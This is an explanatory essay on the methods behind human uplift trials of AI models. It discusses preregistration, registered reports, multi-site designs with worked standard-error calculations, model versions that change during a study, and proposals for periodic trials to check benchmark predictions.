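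The study had no comparison group, because every laboratory used all the reforms. Bak-Coleman and Devezer made this objection in a critique quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023). The laboratories also ran pilot studies before choosing which effects to test. If they dropped the weaker effects then, a high replication rate would be likely with or without preregistration.

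Bak-Coleman and Devezer point out in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the project was originally meant to test a hypothesised "decline effect", in which investigating a phenomenon makes it weaker. The team preregistered that test and found no support for the effect. In the published article, the team put most of those results in a supplement and focused on replicability, using measures and analyses that it wrongly described as preregistered.

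The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after investigating for more than seven months. Its reasons included a "lack of transparency and misstatement of the hypotheses", the missing preregistration, the choice of outcomes and analyses "with knowledge of the data", and incomplete reporting. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, describes reviewing the case for the journal. The paper used "original discoveries" sometimes for effects from the pilots and sometimes for effects from the later, confirmatory studies, which made the replication rate hard to interpret. It also stated that the pilots were preregistered, but Jessica could find plans for only a handful.

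The retraction removes a prominent piece of evidence that the reforms succeed, but it does not show that they fail. Public plans were also useful here, because critics could use them to prove that the published analyses differed from the planned ones, which nobody could do for Amazon's trial.

In a comment on Jessica's post, Gelman argued that preregistration improves research indirectly, by making it harder to get impressive results from a bad study and so giving researchers less reason to run one. It cannot repair a poor measure or a weak theory. He also pointed out that many published papers have similar faults and hardly any are retracted.

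### Registered reports

A registered report adds two stages of outside review to preregistration. In the first stage, reviewers can ask for a larger sample or a better control arm while researchers can still change the design. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the article whatever the result. In the second stage, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that the data support the conclusions, but they cannot reject the article because the findings are uninteresting.

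Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology articles. The data supported that hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary articles and 44 per cent of the registered reports. The small number of registered reports makes their rate uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 33 to 55 per cent, but the gap is still far too large to be chance.

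However, researchers who choose registered reports may differ from those who don't. They are more likely to be replicating an old finding, often because they doubt it. Researchers who expect a null result also have more to gain from guaranteed publication than those who expect a positive one. Either factor would lower the success rate of registered reports even if the format did nothing to reduce bias.

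This objection explains why the figure for registered reports might be unusually low, but not why the figure for ordinary articles is so high. Even if every hypothesis were correct and every study had 90 per cent power, only 90 per cent of the results would be positive. A rate of 44 per cent is more plausible, because it would arise at the same power and the usual significance threshold if a little under half the hypotheses were correct. The comparison is therefore strong evidence of bias in ordinary articles, but a less reliable measure of how much of that bias registered reports remove.

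O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, found relatively little evidence on whether registered reports work as intended, and set out to build a database that closely matches them with ordinary articles. Matching can account for differences in topic or journal, but not for an author's private expectation about the result. *Registered Reports* describes the format as a partial solution to a culture that gives researchers few incentives to run replications or report negative results.

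The guarantee of publication may matter more than the reviewers' advice. Many Labs 5, a project published in 2020, revisited ten replications whose designs had worried the original researchers. Experts reviewed and revised the protocols, and several laboratories ran both the old and the new versions. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the old ones, far below the 0.37 in the original studies. Expert review may help a first trial more than a replication, because the task in a first trial is untested. The Active Site team, for example, might have benefited from reviewers who doubted its estimate of how many novices would succeed unaided.

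A journal's guarantee to publish would help most with company trials, because companies now decide what to publish after seeing the results. But the guarantee does not oblige a company to submit the finished article, so a contract or a regulator would have to require it.

### Whether review can fit a release schedule

Luca Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial, writes in a post for METR that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Journals took an average of about eight and a half months after submission to accept the preregistered studies in the matched comparison. The first stage of a registered report need not take that long, since there are no results to discuss, but even two months would be too slow for a company that waits until its model is ready.

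The company does not have to wait, because reviewers can assess most of the design, including the task, control arm, sample size and analysis, without knowing which model the trial will test. The plan could include a rule for choosing the model, such as the most capable one the company has on the day the trial begins. Peer Community in Registered Reports, a reviewing service, already lets researchers publish several reports from one approved research programme. A laboratory trial could use the same arrangement to test successive models under a single approved protocol.

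If reviewers approve a protocol long in advance and models then improve faster than expected, the task may become so easy that nearly everyone in the AI arm succeeds. The trial could then no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Reviewers could address this by approving several levels of difficulty and a rule for choosing among them.

The trial itself is a bigger obstacle than the review. Active Site's participants worked for eight weeks, after a long period of preparation. Changing how studies are published can't make a trial that long fit between the end of a model's training and its release, though a study in which people write plans for a day or two might fit.

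### Multi-site studies

A result from one laboratory may depend on that laboratory's staff, equipment or the kind of people who volunteer there. A multi-site study averages over these differences, and the laboratories can recruit more people together than any of them could alone.

The best-known multi-site studies in psychology are the Many Labs projects. In the first, published in 2014, Klein and colleagues tested 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and 10 replicated consistently. Many Labs 2, published in 2018, tested 28 effects with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, and 15 replicated.

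Both projects set out to measure variation between sites, because defenders of a failed finding often argue that the replicators had the wrong participants or the wrong setting. They found too little variation to support that argument. In Many Labs 2, 11 of the 28 effects, mostly the larger ones, varied between samples by more than chance would explain, but only one varied at least moderately. Effects that were close to zero overall were generally close to zero at every site, so differences between sites do not explain the failed replications.

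Even moderate variation matters when a trial is small. Suppose 150 people take part, half of them with an AI system, and about 30 per cent of each arm succeed. Chance differences between participants give the estimated effect a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. Now suppose the true effect also differs from site to site, with a standard deviation of 10 points. As an estimate of the average effect across sites, the result from a single site has a standard error of:

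√(7.5² + 10²) ≈ 12.5 points

If the researchers divide the same 150 people among five sites, the variation between sites partly averages out:

√(7.5² + 10²/5) ≈ 8.7 points

The table gives the standard error for 150 people under other assumptions.

| Standard deviation of the effect between sites | One site | Five sites | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 points | 9.0 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
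| 10 points | 12.5 | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| 15 points | 16.8 | 10.0 | 8.9 |

Recruiting more people at a single site cannot solve the problem. If the effect varies by 10 points between sites, the standard error for the average effect stays above 10 even with a million participants. A team at one site cannot measure this variation, so it will normally report a standard error of 7.5. Its 95 per cent confidence interval would contain the average effect only about 76 per cent of the time.

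Nobody knows how much uplift varies between sites. At a success rate of 30 per cent, a variation of 10 percentage points is about 0.2 standard deviations, which is more variation than most effects in Many Labs 2 showed. But those experiments were mostly short computer tasks, and an eight-week laboratory trial leaves more room for differences in teaching, equipment and motivation. The true variation could easily be larger than 10 points for laboratory work and smaller for online persuasion.

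Five sites are also too few to measure the variation between sites well. With 30 people at each site, the standard error for any one site's effect is about 17 points, so the sites' results will differ even if the true effect is the same at all of them. Analysts who estimate the variation from the same five sites should use a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96 for the confidence interval. The interval would then extend about 24 points either side of the estimate. This is almost exactly as wide as an interval from one site that allows for variation between sites, if that variation were already known. Averaging across sites still makes the estimate more accurate, but the data from five small sites cannot prove this.

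Money and security are serious obstacles to multi-site laboratory trials. According to Righetti, most of the cost of the Active Site trial was fixed, and adding another model would be straightforward once a team had recruited its participants. Adding another site would mean paying many of the fixed costs again. Each site would also need its own ethics approval, trained staff and a way to keep the control arm from using AI. In a misuse study, more sites would also expose sensitive material to more people. Studies of persuasion and written advice have few of these problems and would be a better place to start.

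### Models and control arms that change

Multi-site studies in psychology can spread over months because a questionnaire stays the same, but an AI system may change during the study. Paskov and colleagues distinguish two cases. If an update reaches every participant at the same time, the comparison between the arms may still be fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing system rather than of one model. If the update reaches only some participants, people in the same arm have received different treatments.

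The second case could easily arise in a multi-site study. If five laboratories run the protocol one after another, the last may have a much stronger model than the first. The results would then differ between sites for reasons unrelated to the sites. This would not happen if all five ran the protocol at the same time or used a model version that cannot change.

Control participants may also use AI. If one in five of them secretly uses a chatbot and benefits as much as people in the AI arm, the measured effect shrinks by a fifth, and the trial needs about 56 per cent more people to keep the same power. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Paying people for good results makes a trial more realistic but gives control participants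 a stronger reason to cheat.

Even when control participants follow the rules, the control condition changes over time because ordinary software contains more AI every year. Suppose 20 per cent of the control arm and 30 per cent of the AI arm succeed in one trial. Two years later, with AI built into everyday search tools, the figures are 30 and 40 per cent. Both trials show an uplift of 10 points, yet the share of people who can do the task with the best available help has risen by a third. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Researchers can guard against it by reporting each arm's success rate and describing exactly which tools the control arm had.

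A replication could separate some of these changes by using three arms: one without AI, one with the original model and one with a current model. If the original model has about the same effect as before, the first result was probably sound, and the difference between the two models' effects shows how much the technology has improved. If the original model no longer has an effect, either the first result was wrong or the participants and their other tools have changed.

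The interviews also raise a problem that no replication can solve. A trial measures how well people use a model now, but a company releasing the model may want to know how well people will use it after several years of practice. Training participants may give some idea, but a few days of training may not resemble years of everyday use.

### Proposals and progress by late 2026

The simplest proposal is for developers to freeze the model under test. The interviewees wanted a guarantee that a version would not change during a study, a clear label for each version and its settings, and secure access to versions that are not public. Developers already offer dated model versions to programmers, but they also withdraw old ones, and one interviewee's team had lost the version it had planned to use. Researchers cannot run the three-arm replication once a version is withdrawn. Keeping old models available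 costs money, and an old model without its safety filters may still be dangerous, so developers would probably have to limit access to approved researchers.

Shared task libraries would let different teams test different models on the same exercises, as a multi-site study requires. The interviewees expected large savings from developing tasks jointly. But a public task can end up in a model's training data, and participants can look it up, as some did in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. A secret library would be safer but harder for outsiders to criticise, and any fault in a shared task would affect every study that used it. METR's trial of older and newer models on one fixed research task shows that the approach can work within a single organisation. There is no clear sign yet of a field-wide library.

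*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a secure registration service accompanied by a confidential record of results. Government AI institutes would use the record to combine data from different developers. Unlike a registered report, the service would not guarantee publication. It is unclear whether any institute had set up such a service by late 2026, and one could exist without much public notice.

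The same paper suggests using benchmark scores to predict uplift for new models, so that companies would need human trials only for occasional checks and when the prediction was worrying. This would save a lot of money, but there is little data to base the predictions on. The paper's table of earlier studies contains only nine uplift ratios, from several tasks. Benchmark scores were also a poor guide to the Active Site result. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in that trial, had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about solving problems in their own specialties, yet access to the models did not clearly help novices complete the core tasks.

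*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines on topics from blinding to data sharing. It includes a useful standard sentence for reporting a result, which must state the population, the task, the form of AI access, the comparison and the study period. A claim such as "AI does not help novices in the laboratory" would need much more detail to fit this format.

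The guidelines paper, presented at a workshop in 2026, acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. They are also demanding, since a team that plans for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations at the recommended significance threshold of 0.005 needs roughly 330 to 590 people for 80 per cent power. The paper argues against adopting only some of the guidelines, because strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another. That is true of a study's overall credibility, but it is a poor reason to put off the easy steps. Naming one main outcome in advance takes almost no effort, and the heart trials suggest that it can matter a great deal.

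Righetti's proposal deals most directly with the mismatch between long trials and short release schedules. He suggests running in-depth trials about every six months, independently of any particular release, and using benchmarks to test models released in between. Each trial would check whether the benchmarks were still a good guide. Several companies could share the cost, or government institutes could run the trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million Righetti estimates for LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark. He considers skilled staff a greater constraint than money.

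This has some precedent. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the Active Site trial, and the UK AI Security Institute has commissioned a cybersecurity trial of similar size. But no regular series had visibly begun by late 2026. Active Site has said it will repeat its study, which ended more than a year ago.

Trials every six months would also need to be larger, or to overlap. With 150 people in each trial and success rates near 30 per cent, the uplift would have to change by about 30 percentage points between trials for researchers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Adding a third arm of 75 people who use the previous trial's model would reduce that to about 21 points, because researchers could compare the two models directly, but the developer would have to keep the older model available.

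The proposal depends on companies being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than the benchmarks suggested, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards for everyone. Righetti accepts that the proposal does not work for releases that cannot be reversed, or when too much harm could occur before the next trial. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards, so a trial six months later would come too late.
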